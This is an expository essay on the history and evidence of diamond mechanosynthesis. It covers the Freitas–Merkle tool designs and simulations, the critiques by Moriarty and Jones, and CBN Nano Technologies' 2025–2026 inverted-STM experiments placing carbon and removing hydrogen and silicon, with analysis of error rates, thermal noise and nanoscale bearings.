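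In 2004, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle studied what happens when carbon pairs land in the wrong place on bare diamond. A second pair that lands close to the first can settle into any of 19 arrangements. Five of these need more than 0.5 eV to reach the best arrangement, so they would be lasting defects at room temperature. Three pairs have 35 possible arrangements, ten of which would be lasting defects. The same year, David Mann, Freitas, Merkle and colleagues simulated the silicon and germanium versions of the tool working on the same kind of surface, and calculated how to recharge them with acetylene.

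### Moriarty and Phoenix, 2004–2005

Philip Moriarty, whose group at the University of Nottingham manipulates single molecules with scanning probe microscopes, was a much better critic of these proposals than Smalley because he asked how he would carry them out himself. When Chris Phoenix invited him to expand on his criticisms of Drexler's ideas, he replied with an eight-page letter. The physicist Richard Jones discussed the letter in December 2004 in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. The next month he published the whole correspondence there, by then 56 pages long.

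Moriarty's letter concentrated on how to make the first tool. Freitas had posted a process for this in January 2004, which KurzweilAI's *How To Make a Nanodiamond* (2004) later reprinted. A chemist would make the tool molecule in bulk and attach it to a surface with its tip pointing down. Chemical vapour deposition would then grow a diamond handle around it, and the handle would be broken off the surface with the tool attached. Moriarty doubted that the diamond would grow into the inverted pyramid this requires. Phoenix had written that experimenters had already grown diamond in this way on other molecules, but Moriarty answered that they had grown crystals from seed molecules, not inverted pyramids.

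Phoenix replied that Freitas had a second method, pressing a broken microscope tip onto the molecule so that they bond. The bonds would form at random, but the tool might be good enough for experiments. Moriarty then quoted Freitas's own judgement that this would produce an inferior tool, with poor control over the position, orientation, number and stiffness of the attached molecules. Moriarty was right that this matters, because the calculations assume a tool that arrives in a known position. But his objections cover only two ways of making the tool, and others may exist.

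Moriarty's objection about crowding was a better version of the fat fingers problem. In one reaction in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, two tools approach at right angles and have to meet within a few tenths of a nanometre of each other. Moriarty said that real tips don't have sharp edges. The diamond tips he knew of, shaped with an ion beam, had a radius of about 30 nanometres, and he thought even a one-nanometre radius would be too blunt. A commenter replied that Drexler meant the reaction for a mature technology with much better tips, so today's tips are not evidence against it. That is a fair defence of the reaction in principle, but it doesn't help anyone who has to start with today's tips. By Moriarty's account, when he raised the problem with Drexler, he was told that the reaction wasn't fundamental and another would do.

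Jones objected to this way of answering, writing that each reaction designers discard takes them further from a system that can make any combination of atoms that chemistry allows. This is true, though a nanofactory might need far fewer combinations. Moriarty added that a design that works in one material can't simply be transferred to another. Additions of the same kind of group to diamond might be similar, but adding one carbon atom takes a very different tool from adding two.

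Surfaces can also rearrange themselves when a machine removes hydrogen, because the exposed atoms may bond to each other before the next tool arrives. Physicists call this reconstruction, and Jones stressed its importance in *Quotations for the week* on Soft Machines. The usual answer is to leave hydrogen everywhere except at the build site, but that makes the cycle longer. Proponents accept the problem, and the Nanofactory Collaboration's list of unsolved challenges includes designing reaction sequences that minimize reconstruction of the surface and the tools.

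Moriarty also worried about reliability. He had set out a seven-step sequence for adding carbon to diamond, in which the machine had to put down one tool and pick up another, and he considered it far beyond current capability. The carbon-pair tool had succeeded in only about 20% of simulated attempts, which he thought was a bad sign for any experiment. He also said that completing one cycle would not "open the flood gates" to molecular manufacturing.

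The exchange ended better than Drexler's with Smalley, because Moriarty and Freitas agreed to keep working on the chemistry together, even though Moriarty had become a firmer critic of molecular manufacturing. Their talks led to a British government-funded project on diamond mechanosynthesis at Nottingham, which, according to the Nanofactory Collaboration, was to begin experiments in October 2008.

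### Simulations at finite temperature

Peng and colleagues, again including Freitas and Merkle, returned to the carbon-pair tool in 2006. They simulated the motion of the atoms at 80 K and at room temperature on a diamond surface of about 200 atoms, using DFT to calculate the forces. This took over 100,000 processor hours, or more than 11 years on one processor, according to the Foresight Institute's *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*. The germanium tool placed its carbon pair successfully at both temperatures. The silicon tool was controllable only at 80 K, and the tin tool became distorted after use.

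They also calculated how far out of position the tool could be and still succeed. For a carbon pair with no neighbours, the tool could be off by 0.05 nanometres in one direction and 0.1 in the other, and by 30 degrees in rotation. For a pair that had to fit into a gap between two others, the tolerance in one direction fell to 0.03 nanometres, about a fifth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Thermal motion uses up part of this tolerance, and the team found that adding a crossbar to the tool's handle halved the uncertainty in the pair's position.

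This is a large improvement on the 20% that Moriarty complained about, and it came from the same family of tools. But a simulation that needs this much computing can follow only a small number of placements. It can't show whether a tool fails once in a thousand attempts or once in a billion, and a factory needs something close to the second rate. The surface was also bare diamond, so the simulation did not cover removing hydrogen beforehand or restoring it afterwards.

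### The 2008 toolset

Freitas and Merkle then tried to write down a complete set of reactions. Merkle's 1997 attempt used nine main tools and at least six elements, but it relied on an unspecified "vitamin molecule" and left most of the reaction sequences incomplete. After three years' work, they published *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008), which also has nine tools but uses only carbon, germanium and hydrogen. Three tools do the main jobs of removing hydrogen, adding hydrogen and placing carbon pairs, and the other six are handles and tools for moving smaller groups. The feedstock is four simple gases: methane, acetylene, hydrogen and digermane, a compound of germanium and hydrogen.

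In "A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis" (2008), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle analysed 1,620 arrangements of tools and surfaces with B3LYP, a standard quantum-chemistry method, and arrived at 65 reaction sequences with 328 steps. To save computing time, they calculated the shape of each arrangement with a crude description of the electrons, then its energy with a better one. They also identified 354 distinct unwanted reactions. They expected the steps to be highly reliable at 80 K and moderately reliable at room temperature.

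The nine tools can build and recharge one another, starting from a flat diamond surface or a single adamantane cage. They can also extend the main diamond surfaces without limit, and make graphene and carbon nanotubes. The 65 reaction sequences are the most detailed answer to Smalley's complaint about the short list of reactions, and they include the recharging that he and Moriarty had both asked about in different ways. They don't cover the machinery that moves the tools, and a factory that made everything from carbon, germanium and hydrogen would lack most of the elements in ordinary electronics.

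The count of unwanted reactions is less reassuring, because it depends on how many Freitas and Merkle thought of. The 354 they listed come to about one per step, whereas Peng and colleagues had found 19 possible arrangements for just two carbon pairs. Some of the 354 may threaten many steps, and many steps may have few possible unwanted reactions. Allis, Freitas, Merkle and Brian Helfrich later ran a more automated search for defects. They used volunteers' home computers to simulate distorting tools violently and see what shapes they settled into, and published the results of 200,000 calculations in 2011. To cover so many shapes, they had to use methods much cruder than DFT.

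The tools' paths also needed more work. In 2010, Freitas and colleagues in Russia published what the Foresight Institute's *Modeling the recharging of used hydrogen abstraction tool* called the first study of the best tool movements for a complete reaction sequence. The study covered only one of the 65 sequences, the recharging of the tool that removes hydrogen.

Freitas and Merkle also proposed a new way to make the first precise tool. Their patent, filed in 2008, describes making it with commercially available microscope tips, which are sharp but imprecise. This avoids the inverted pyramid, but the starting tip still has to reach one chosen atom without touching its neighbours, so Moriarty's objection about blunt tips still applies. When Jones criticised the field in *IEEE Spectrum* that year, Freitas and Merkle responded in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path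 to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), calling several of his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers".

Research on these tools then largely disappeared from the journals. According to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of the few people who did this work, the last academic papers appeared in 2011 and patent applications took their place. A preprint followed in 2025 with microscope images of germanium-bearing tool molecules on silicon, a different surface from the one in the calculations. The Collaboration's bibliography still has no entries under experiments with tools for building diamond.

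## What has been done in the laboratory, 1990 to 2026

In 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used a scanning tunneling microscope to drag xenon atoms across a cold nickel surface and arrange them into the company's initials. The demonstration made or broke no covalent bonds, because xenon hardly reacts with anything and its atoms were only weakly bound to the metal.

By the mid-1990s, experimenters could break single bonds. Electrons from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope can knock one hydrogen atom off a hydrogen-covered silicon surface, leaving a reactive spot where a gas such as phosphine will stick. Researchers have used this method to make a transistor from a single phosphorus atom. The method controls where each gas molecule lands but not its orientation. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam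 and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method has placed only a few elements with atomic precision, including phosphorus and arsenic.

In 2000, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues carried out every step of a reaction with a microscope tip. They split molecules with electrons, pushed the fragments along a metal surface and joined them. Chemists have since made many structures in similar ways, most of them flat and on metal surfaces.

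### Bonds broken by force alone

These methods use an electric current to break the bonds. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues broke them by force alone, using an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between a sharp tip and a surface. With no voltage applied, they gently pressed the tip onto a chosen atom in a silicon surface until the atom came out. They also put an atom back into a hole. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues made the tip and the surface swap atoms, and used these swaps to write "Si" in silicon atoms in a layer of tin at room temperature.

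Both experiments count as mechanosynthesis because position and pressure determined which bonds formed. But the last few atoms of the tip were in whatever arrangement sharpening and earlier contacts had left, so the experimenters could not treat the tip as a tool with known chemistry.

Philip Moriarty did not count the 2003 experiment when he debated advocates of molecular manufacturing in Nottingham in 2005. He told them that "there has not been a single mechanosynthesis experiment" and that nobody had pulled a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, which he called the most basic step. He then won funding to try it himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* summarised a later interview in which he said the diamond work was not going well and the silicon work was a little more hopeful.

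In 2012, Moriarty's group published a study of how the state of an atomic force microscope's tip changes what the microscope records on silicon at 5 K. Another paper that year was about how a single fullerene, a cage of carbon atoms, was oriented on the end of a tip. Both papers deal with a problem that had limited the earlier experiments, in which researchers did not know what the tip looked like.

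In the interview, Moriarty still called himself a sceptic. He did not believe that anyone could scale the technique up to make large objects from arbitrary materials. He objected mainly to the claim that the same approach would work for nearly every element, and he praised Drexler's *Nanosystems* for choosing its materials carefully. He was fairly optimistic about the instruments, and hoped that by 2040 a researcher could tell a computer to build a nanostructure and leave all the details to it.

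### The inverted microscope

Most of the new evidence comes from one company, CBN Nano Technologies of Ottawa. It began as Nanofactory Corporation, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. CBN Nano Technologies released three preprints between December 2025 and June 2026, and Freitas and Merkle co-authored all three.

An ordinary scanning tunneling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat sample. The CBN team reversed this arrangement, moving a flat-ended probe over tall molecules standing on a surface. As the probe passes over each molecule, current flows through the molecule and the instrument records an image of the probe's end, which is also the build site. An operator can make one molecule react with the probe, then move the probe over a fresh molecule to see what has changed.

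Barrera and colleagues make the probe by etching silicon into a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall, with a point under 20 nanometres in radius, then heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes. The heat blunts the point to a radius of about a micrometre and leaves a clean terrace at the top, tens of nanometres across, with its atoms in the regular pattern of a silicon crystal. The team could repeat the heating at least a dozen times and get a similar surface each time. Their earlier method, pressing the probe into the sample and pulling it away under high voltage, took from a few hours to a month to produce a good probe.

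The molecule consists of an adamantane cage with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three legs attach the cage to the silicon below. On top, the germanium holds two carbon atoms joined by a triple bond, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. Raising the voltage removes the iodine and leaves a carbon with an unpaired electron. Musgrave, Merkle and colleagues studied this reactive group in 1991 as a way of removing hydrogen from diamond. Ultraviolet light is known to break bonds between carbon and iodine, and it changes the images in the same way as the voltage does, which is good evidence that the team has identified the exposed group correctly.

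The design avoids two of Moriarty's objections from 2004, about growing diamond handles and blunt tips. Chemists make the tool molecules in bulk and evaporate them onto the sample, so they need no diamond handle. The probe can be blunt because the molecule is the sharp part. But the operator has to search for molecules that landed upright, and some of them break during use. The probe and the sample must be parallel to within a degree or two.

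### Removing hydrogen

The team tested hydrogen removal first. They covered the end of the probe with hydrogen and lined up one hydrogen atom with a molecule whose iodine they had removed. Then they set the voltage to zero, so that no current could break the bond. They brought the two surfaces 0.2 nanometres closer, drew them apart and took an image. They repeated this, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, until something changed. In the example they describe most fully, the reaction happened at 0.35 nanometres. The molecule then gave a different kind of image, and a bright spot appeared on the probe where the hydrogen had been. The same spot appeared when they imaged the probe with a second molecule.

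All this happened at 4.4 K, where heat gives almost no help in crossing an energy barrier. The team's DFT calculation shows why the reaction still works. When the surfaces are further apart, the hydrogen has to cross a barrier of about 1.2 eV to move from silicon to carbon. The barrier shrinks as the surfaces come closer and vanishes at a certain distance. The hydrogen then moves to the carbon, where its energy is about 2 eV lower, and stays there when the surfaces separate.

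The tool removed one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. It seems to have broken before the other trial, so it went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area.

According to the preprint's supplement, only 20 of the 27 hydrogen atoms removed were the ones the team had targeted. The team then tried to remove a second hydrogen to make a particular pair of bare sites. They removed a single atom in all 24 trials, but got the intended pair in only 21. Removing an atom was therefore more reliable than choosing which one to remove, which matters because the main argument for mechanosynthesis is that position decides which atom reacts. These figures come from early tests, though, and some errors can be repaired. A bare site sometimes hops to the position next to it, and the team could push it back with the microscope.

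### Placing carbon

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule to add atoms instead of removing them. They first used voltage pulses to expose two silicon atoms that faced each other across a trough between two rows on the hydrogen-covered probe. This is essentially the method from the 1990s, although they could also have removed the hydrogen mechanically.

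They then centred an uncapped molecule under the pair of bare sites, set the voltage to zero and moved the surfaces closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres. By their calculation, the outer carbon bonds to one of the silicon atoms, and pulling the surfaces apart stretches the connection until the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The two carbons then tip over and bond to the second silicon atom. The germanium bond nearly always broke first, although the calculated strengths of the two competing bonds are almost equal.

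Repeating the procedure with fresh molecules let the team place carbon pairs in patterns, the largest of which was an X made of nine pairs. They could also place a second carbon pair onto an earlier one, forming a carbon–carbon bond and a chain of four carbon atoms attached to the silicon at both ends. Nobody had reported this structure before. To test how repeatable the steps were, they built two such chains side by side, in this order:

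| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on two bare silicon sites | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair to a four-carbon chain | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

The yield was lowest in the most crowded step, but that step had only 32 trials, so the difference could partly be chance. One unwanted product appeared repeatedly in that step. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the molecule may have bonded to the finished chain instead of the pair beside it, or that the new chain may have attached to its neighbour. Across all four steps, 24 of the 351 trials failed. In nine of the failures, the molecule took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site instead of delivering its carbon. The team believes that one other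 trial pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

The microscope does not identify elements directly, so the team had to infer what they had made. For the carbon pairs, the evidence is good. The images match simulations, the tool's own image changes in the same way each time, and other arrangements of two carbons would have a different symmetry. The same structure also appears when electrons strip the hydrogen from acetylene on silicon, a completely different way of making it. CBN researchers described those experiments in another preprint in July 2026, and *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on co-author Damian Allis's blog Somewhereville, describes them as a deliberate cross-check.

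The team had no such cross-check for the four-carbon chain. They identified it from changes in the tool's image, from calculations in which it is the most stable arrangement by more than 2 eV, and from a simulated image that mostly matches the real one. One feature in the simulation is missing from the experiment, which the team attributes to limited resolution. They are probably right about the chain, but it is the least certain of their products.

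### Removing silicon

The hydrogen in these experiments protects the surface everywhere except at the chosen sites. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same molecule on bare silicon, without hydrogen. In a separate set of 197 trials, the molecule delivered its carbon pair 107 times (54%). Often it pulled out a silicon atom instead. Even when delivered, the pair could settle in any of three positions. The team could therefore aim for a particular arrangement through only about five steps in a row.

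They then redesigned the molecule to do the unwanted reaction on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more strongly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule had fewer ways to stand on the surface. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 K and all 100 trials at 77 K, and it never left carbon behind.

Blue and colleagues credit this to the exchange of a single atom. That is the most likely explanation, but they changed the legs at the same time, so the trials don't separate the two effects. A run of 163 successes is also consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. The count records only which reaction took place, so it doesn't include damage to the rest of the surface. In some cases the tool removed one silicon atom and knocked its neighbour loose onto the surface.

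The team showed that they could fix this kind of mistake by picking up the loose atom with another tool molecule. They also removed about ten silicon atoms, one after another, to cut an L shape into the surface at 77 K. Their simulation of the result shows only "a plausible final structure", because the exposed atoms underneath rearrange themselves. Jones had warned about such reconstruction in his criticism of mechanosynthesis.

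### Fat and sticky fingers

These experiments are strong evidence against Smalley's claim that the finger problems are fundamental. He expected a finger for every atom, but CBN's microscope uses one molecule and one flat surface, and the operator does not steer the neighbouring atoms or the individual atoms of the molecule. Moriarty had reached a similar conclusion without these results. In the interview that IEEE Spectrum summarised, he said that Smalley's objections to the physical chemistry of Drexler's proposals were flawed, although he thought Smalley had raised other important criticisms.

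The unwanted removal of hydrogen atoms and the 84% yield beside a finished chain suggest that crowding still causes errors. Smalley argued that crowding made the reactions impossible, but it made them fail between 3% and 16% of the time.

The sticky fingers problem turned out much as Freitas and Merkle had predicted, with some tools releasing their carbon and others keeping it. The germanium tool released its carbon in most trials on prepared, hydrogen-covered silicon and in about half the trials on bare silicon. The carbon version never released it, as its designers intended. Whether a finger sticks therefore depends on the tool and the surface it touches, and chemists can change both. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a publication about cryonics (preserving people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them), similarly concludes that the fat and sticky fingers problems are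 matters of design in these limited systems.

The CBN reactions also take place between dry surfaces in a vacuum, which Smalley had considered an unlikely setting for precise chemistry.

The experiments do much less to answer his objection that only a very short list of reactions would work. CBN has now demonstrated four: taking hydrogen from silicon, putting carbon pairs on silicon, adding carbon pairs to other carbon pairs, and taking silicon from silicon. Two closely related molecules carried out all four reactions on one face of one kind of crystal. By comparison, the toolset for building diamond that Freitas and Merkle published in 2008 has 328 reaction steps.

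### Diamond, room temperature and used tools

None of the CBN reactions took place on diamond, so the team has not done the experiment that Moriarty asked for in 2005. Silicon is an easier place to start because its hydrogen atoms are less tightly bound than diamond's and more widely spaced, at over 0.3 nanometres apart compared with about 0.25. The seven off-target removals happened on a surface where aiming should be easier than on diamond. Barrera and colleagues expect the method to extend to other materials, including carbon.

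These experiments were also done at very low temperatures. The carbon reactions took place at 4 K, and only the removal of silicon has been reported to work at 77 K. The carbon structures stayed unchanged for days or weeks, but almost nothing moves at 4 K. Some structures were unstable even in the cold, including the hole left by a single missing silicon atom. Sugimoto's swaps of tin and silicon show that some mechanical reactions between solids work at room temperature, but not that a molecular tool on flexible legs could hold its position well enough there.

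Each CBN molecule works only once, so after it has given up its carbon or taken an atom, the operator moves to another one on the sample. This is convenient in a laboratory because a surface can hold many molecules. But every tool is still made by ordinary chemistry, and no molecule has been through the recharging cycle that Freitas and Merkle proposed. A factory that needed a new tool for every reaction would depend on a chemical industry for its tools.

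The products are small and mostly lie on the surface. The X pattern contains 18 carbon atoms in nine pairs, which bond to the silicon but not to each other. The longest continuous chain is four atoms. Nobody has used these reactions to build a solid block, close a ring of atoms or make a part that comes free of the surface. Operators have so far used only straight up-and-down movements in the reactions, although the microscope can move in three dimensions. Barrera and colleagues suggest that more complicated paths could steer reactions that a simple approach can't.

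The process is also slow. The operator finds a good molecule, removes its iodine, lines it up, and records a new image after each small increase in depth. A scanning tunneling microscope typically needs minutes for an image, and it performs one reaction at a time. Most of these precautions are for research, and a production machine already set to the right depth could skip them. But it would still need a way to detect failures, since several of these reactions fail more than once in 20 attempts.

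### Checks from outside the company

The people who did this work have long argued for molecular manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle helped to conceive the experiments, and Allis designed carbon-pair tools with Drexler two decades ago. Blue and colleagues state that they all work or have worked for CBN, that patent filings cover parts of the work, and that the company wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. The underlying data aren't public because the company treats them as intellectual property, but the team will consider reasonable academic requests. The Canadian government paid for part of the research, and the Canadian Bank Note Company also funded it.

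This is a good reason for a second laboratory to repeat the work, but it doesn't make the results wrong. The team published its failures along with its successes, and its supplement includes the off-target count for the hydrogen experiment, which anyone trying to oversell the result would have left out. The three preprints use the same instrument, family of molecules and method of interpreting images, so a mistake in that method could affect all three. CBN has described how to synthesize the molecules in a patent and a separate preprint. Another group would find it harder to reproduce the custom-built microscope and the probes.

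By early October 2026, none of the three preprints seems to have appeared in a journal, and no other group seems to have replicated the work. *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools* (Blue, Ahmed and colleagues), an abstract for a 2026 conference, lists the hydrogen preprint as submitted for peer review. The company also presented the method at the Canadian Association of Physicists' congress in Ottawa in June, in *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026).

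Reactions so far have come mainly from technology sites and enthusiasts. Future Timeline (2026), a website about future technology, noted the extreme cold and the lack of peer review, but still described atom-by-atom fabrication as moving from theory to the laboratory. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) called the carbon work another step towards advanced nanotechnology, but still some way from the matter compilers in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*.

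Allis claims much more. His biography on Somewhereville credits the company with resolving a feasibility debate that lasted more than three decades. That is fair if the debate was about whether a machine can position a reactive molecule and make the intended bond in a vacuum, but not if it was about whether whole manufacturing systems are feasible, which the National Research Council had left open. Biostasis, which is sympathetic to the field, is more careful. It asks whether anyone can reload the tools, transfer more elements, build three-dimensional structures, run the process in parallel and replicate it independently.

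The company is already working on some of these questions. According to Biostasis, the company's conference abstracts describe experiments with carbon groups that also contain hydrogen. Unlike a bare carbon pair, a pair with hydrogen at one end has two different ends, so the operator must control which way it points as well as where it goes. Building diamond would require similar control, because each new carbon must be placed with its remaining bonds facing the right way for the next one.

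## From single reactions to working machines and computers

When Cowie and colleagues placed carbon pairs on prepared silicon, 93% of attempts worked. A machine that repeated this step without correcting its failures would get ten placements in a row right about half the time, and 100 in a row about 0.07% of the time. Machines and computers need millions or billions of placements, so the second premise depends first on how often a step fails and whether failures can be corrected.

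### Errors and inspection

A million carbon atoms make a diamond cube about 18 nanometres on a side, a plausible size for a small machine part. If a machine adds the atoms one at a time and nine in ten parts must be perfect, it can make only about one error in ten million placements. CBN's failure rate is about 700,000 times higher than that.

Inspection could close much of the gap. If the machine checks every placement and redoes the bad ones, the only faults left are those it misses. At a 7% failure rate, it would have to miss no more than about one fault in 700,000.

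Every fault would also have to be repairable. A repair tool could replace the hydrogen atoms that CBN's tool sometimes took by mistake. Taleana Huff and colleagues showed in 2017 that a microscope tip carrying hydrogen can mechanically cap a single exposed silicon atom. But 11 of the 24 failures in the carbon experiments were one-off changes that the team could not explain, and nobody can plan a repair without knowing what the damage is. If one placement in a thousand did irreparable damage, a million-atom part would have about a thousand permanent faults.

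Checking also takes time. At one microscope image a minute, a million checks would take almost two years. The Nanofactory Collaboration expects early experiments may need a check between steps, but thinks eliminating these checks is probably the key to running many machines in parallel. It raises the possibility of measuring position and force during each reaction, which would take no extra time. This would work only if right and wrong products gave clearly different readings.

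A factory could instead build small blocks, test them, throw away the bad ones and join the rest. At CBN's failure rate, a block of ten placements comes out perfect about half the time, and a block of 1,000 almost never does. If the failure rate were one in 10,000, nine out of ten blocks of 1,000 atoms would be perfect, and a million-atom part would need 1,000 good ones. The factory would still have to test each block and join them all without a serious mistake. So mechanosynthesis could be useful before it reaches one error in ten million, but it does need to be hundreds of times more reliable than it is now. Some faults also matter less than others. A missing atom deep inside a strut would weaken it slightly, while an extra atom on a bearing surface might jam it.

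### Thermal noise

Even a perfect reaction will go wrong if heat shakes the tool too far from its site. A held tool behaves roughly like a weight on a spring. Its typical distance from where it should be, σ, is

σ = √(k_B T ÷ k_s)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and k_s is the stiffness, meaning the sideways force needed for each metre of movement. Suppose the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre. At 300 K, about room temperature, k_B T is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing by 10 and taking the square root gives 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.020 nanometres. At 4 K the answer is about 0.0023 nanometres.

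If a tool working on diamond misses whenever it strays more than about 0.125 nanometres, halfway to the next hydrogen, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives roughly one miss in a billion attempts at room temperature. Halving the stiffness raises this to about one in 70,000.

Crowded sites are harder, because the tightest gap in Peng and colleagues' 2006 simulations left a tolerance of only 0.03 nanometres. A tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would be outside that range about 14% of the time at room temperature, and about 0.4% of the time at 80 K. These figures are only a rough guide to the failure rate, because a vibrating tool passes through the right position many times while it is near the surface. But they suggest that a room-temperature machine would need a much stiffer tool for difficult sites than for easy ones.

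Thermal noise can't explain most of CBN's errors, because at 4 K it is tiny even for a fairly flexible molecule. Cowie and colleagues suggest other reasons why the tool sometimes took a hydrogen atom instead of delivering carbon. The molecule may bend sideways as it approaches, the hydrogen may cross by quantum tunnelling, or the operator may have aimed inaccurately, and cooling would not prevent any of these.

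Bigger building blocks can also reduce the effect of noise. At a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015), in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, considered sites a nanometre apart. He calculated that a stiffness of only 0.25 newtons per metre would keep errors below one in 10¹⁴, so people could build the machine from folded protein or DNA. He counted an error only when the tool strayed the full nanometre to the next site. If straying halfway were enough to cause an error, the rate would be about one in 10,000. The true rate depends on how far from a site the tool can still react with it, which an experiment could measure.

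### Bearings, gears and arms

Drexler's *Nanosystems* relies mainly on stiff materials to limit thermal vibration. A solid diamond post 100 nanometres long and 20 thick, fixed at one end, has a sideways stiffness of about 24 newtons per metre at its tip. At room temperature the tip would vibrate by about 0.013 nanometres. A post of the same shape made of protein, which is several hundred times softer, would vibrate by about 0.24 nanometres, almost the distance between hydrogen atoms on a diamond surface. Doubling a post's thickness makes it 16 times stiffer, so the positioning arm in *Nanosystems* is stout and contains about four million atoms. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, a student's chapter-by-chapter assessment, says that even this design is not well understood and doubts that it would be the first arm anyone built.

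For the arm's joints, Drexler designed bearings in which a shaft turns inside a close-fitting sleeve. Both surfaces are capped with atoms that don't readily react and that repel each other at close range, so the shaft stays centred without oil. The surfaces are smooth but still slightly bumpy at this scale. If the shaft and the sleeve each have ten evenly spaced bumps, all ten catch at once, and the shaft tends to stick in ten positions. If the shaft has nine bumps and the sleeve ten, the shaft meets 90 much smaller obstacles in each turn. Gears work by the same repulsion, with rows of atoms as teeth.

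The factory in *Nanosystems* uses mills, which carry tools and workpieces past each other along fixed paths and repeat one operation, and arms, which can follow a program. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes ten stages, with mills doing the early ones and arms the later ones. Rintamaki's list of headline claims includes a million reactions per second for each device and machinery that cycles a billion times a second.

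Nobody has built any of these designs, though some related parts have been simulated. In 1997 Jie Han, Al Globus and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center simulated gears made of carbon nanotubes with small rings of carbon for teeth. The gears worked at up to 50 to 100 billion turns a second at room temperature. Above that speed the teeth slipped, but no bonds broke. The software drove one gear directly and held the end of the other in place. A real machine would have to do both with parts that also vibrate.

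### Jones's challenges

Richard Jones made this point about the supports, and several others, after the Nottingham debate of 2005. Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* presents his objections as research questions, which is much more useful than claiming the machines are impossible. He said that if he were refereeing a $50 million proposal for molecular manufacturing, he would reject it, award $2 million to study these questions, and ask the proponents to come back in two years. One challenge was how to get from today's tools to diamond machinery, and he told Open Philanthropy (2014) that he saw more promise in machines that work as biological ones do. The other five challenges concern the machinery itself.

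**Noise in the whole machine.** Jones accepted Drexler's method for calculating thermal noise but objected that Drexler had applied it only to the tip of a positioning arm. In simulations with software from Nanorex, a company that made design tools for molecular machines, the moving parts wobbled visibly even though the program pinned the machine at fixed points. Real mountings would wobble too. If a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre sits on a mounting with the same stiffness, the combined stiffness is 5, and the error rate in the earlier example rises from one in a billion to one in 70,000. A designer can make the mounting stiffer, so this doesn't rule out the machines, but somebody has to simulate the whole assembly.

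**Surface rearrangement.** The reconstruction that can spoil a build site can also damage finished parts, because small parts have most of their atoms on or near a surface and many proposed parts contain strained bonds. Jones pointed out that some tiny diamond particles are most stable with a graphite-like coating. Freitas and Merkle replied that most diamond nanocrystals don't turn to graphite if other atoms cap their surfaces. Both can be true, because the capped crystals are not strained and a part under construction has uncapped patches.

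A part doesn't have to be in its most stable form if the barrier to rearranging is high enough. In a part with 10,000 atoms, if each site had a barrier of 1.46 eV, one site would rearrange about once a year at 300 K and about every 25 seconds at 400 K. Breaking a normal carbon–carbon bond in diamond takes much more energy than this, but rearranging a strained surface may take less. When a commenter cited the 2006 simulations as an answer, Jones correctly replied that they had tested the placement of carbon, not the stability of the rotors and gears it was meant to build. The Nanofactory Collaboration accepts that the usual simulations, which take little compute, can't settle the question and that quantum calculations of finished parts are needed.

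**Friction and heat.** Sliding parts a few micrometres across often stick so badly that the device fails, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* acknowledges that ordinary sliding bearings don't work at that size. Proponents expect perfect, clean surfaces to behave differently. Jones agreed that friction between clean diamond surfaces should be low, but he cited simulations published in 1992 by Judith Harrison and colleagues, which gave much higher values than the estimates in *Nanosystems* wherever the two could be compared directly. He also doubted that friction was the right concept for such small parts, and thought it better to ask how quickly energy leaks from the intended motion into random vibration. At least one of the Nanorex simulations showed this leak clearly.

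Freitas and Merkle answered that experiments had demonstrated superlubricity, the near-frictionless sliding of surfaces whose atomic patterns don't match. Nested carbon nanotubes are good evidence for this. In 2003 Alex Zettl's group at Berkeley built a motor a few hundred nanometres across whose metal rotor turned on a bearing made of nested nanotubes. The group used chip-making methods and a nanotube grown in bulk, so the motor shows that such bearings can work, but not that anyone can build them from diamond atom by atom.

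Higher friction would probably make the machines slower, not useless. In the kind of friction Drexler calculated, drag is proportional to speed, so heat output increases with the square of the speed. If friction were 100 times higher than his estimate, a machine running ten times slower would produce heat at the same rate. Running slower wouldn't help, though, if a part stuck before it started to move.

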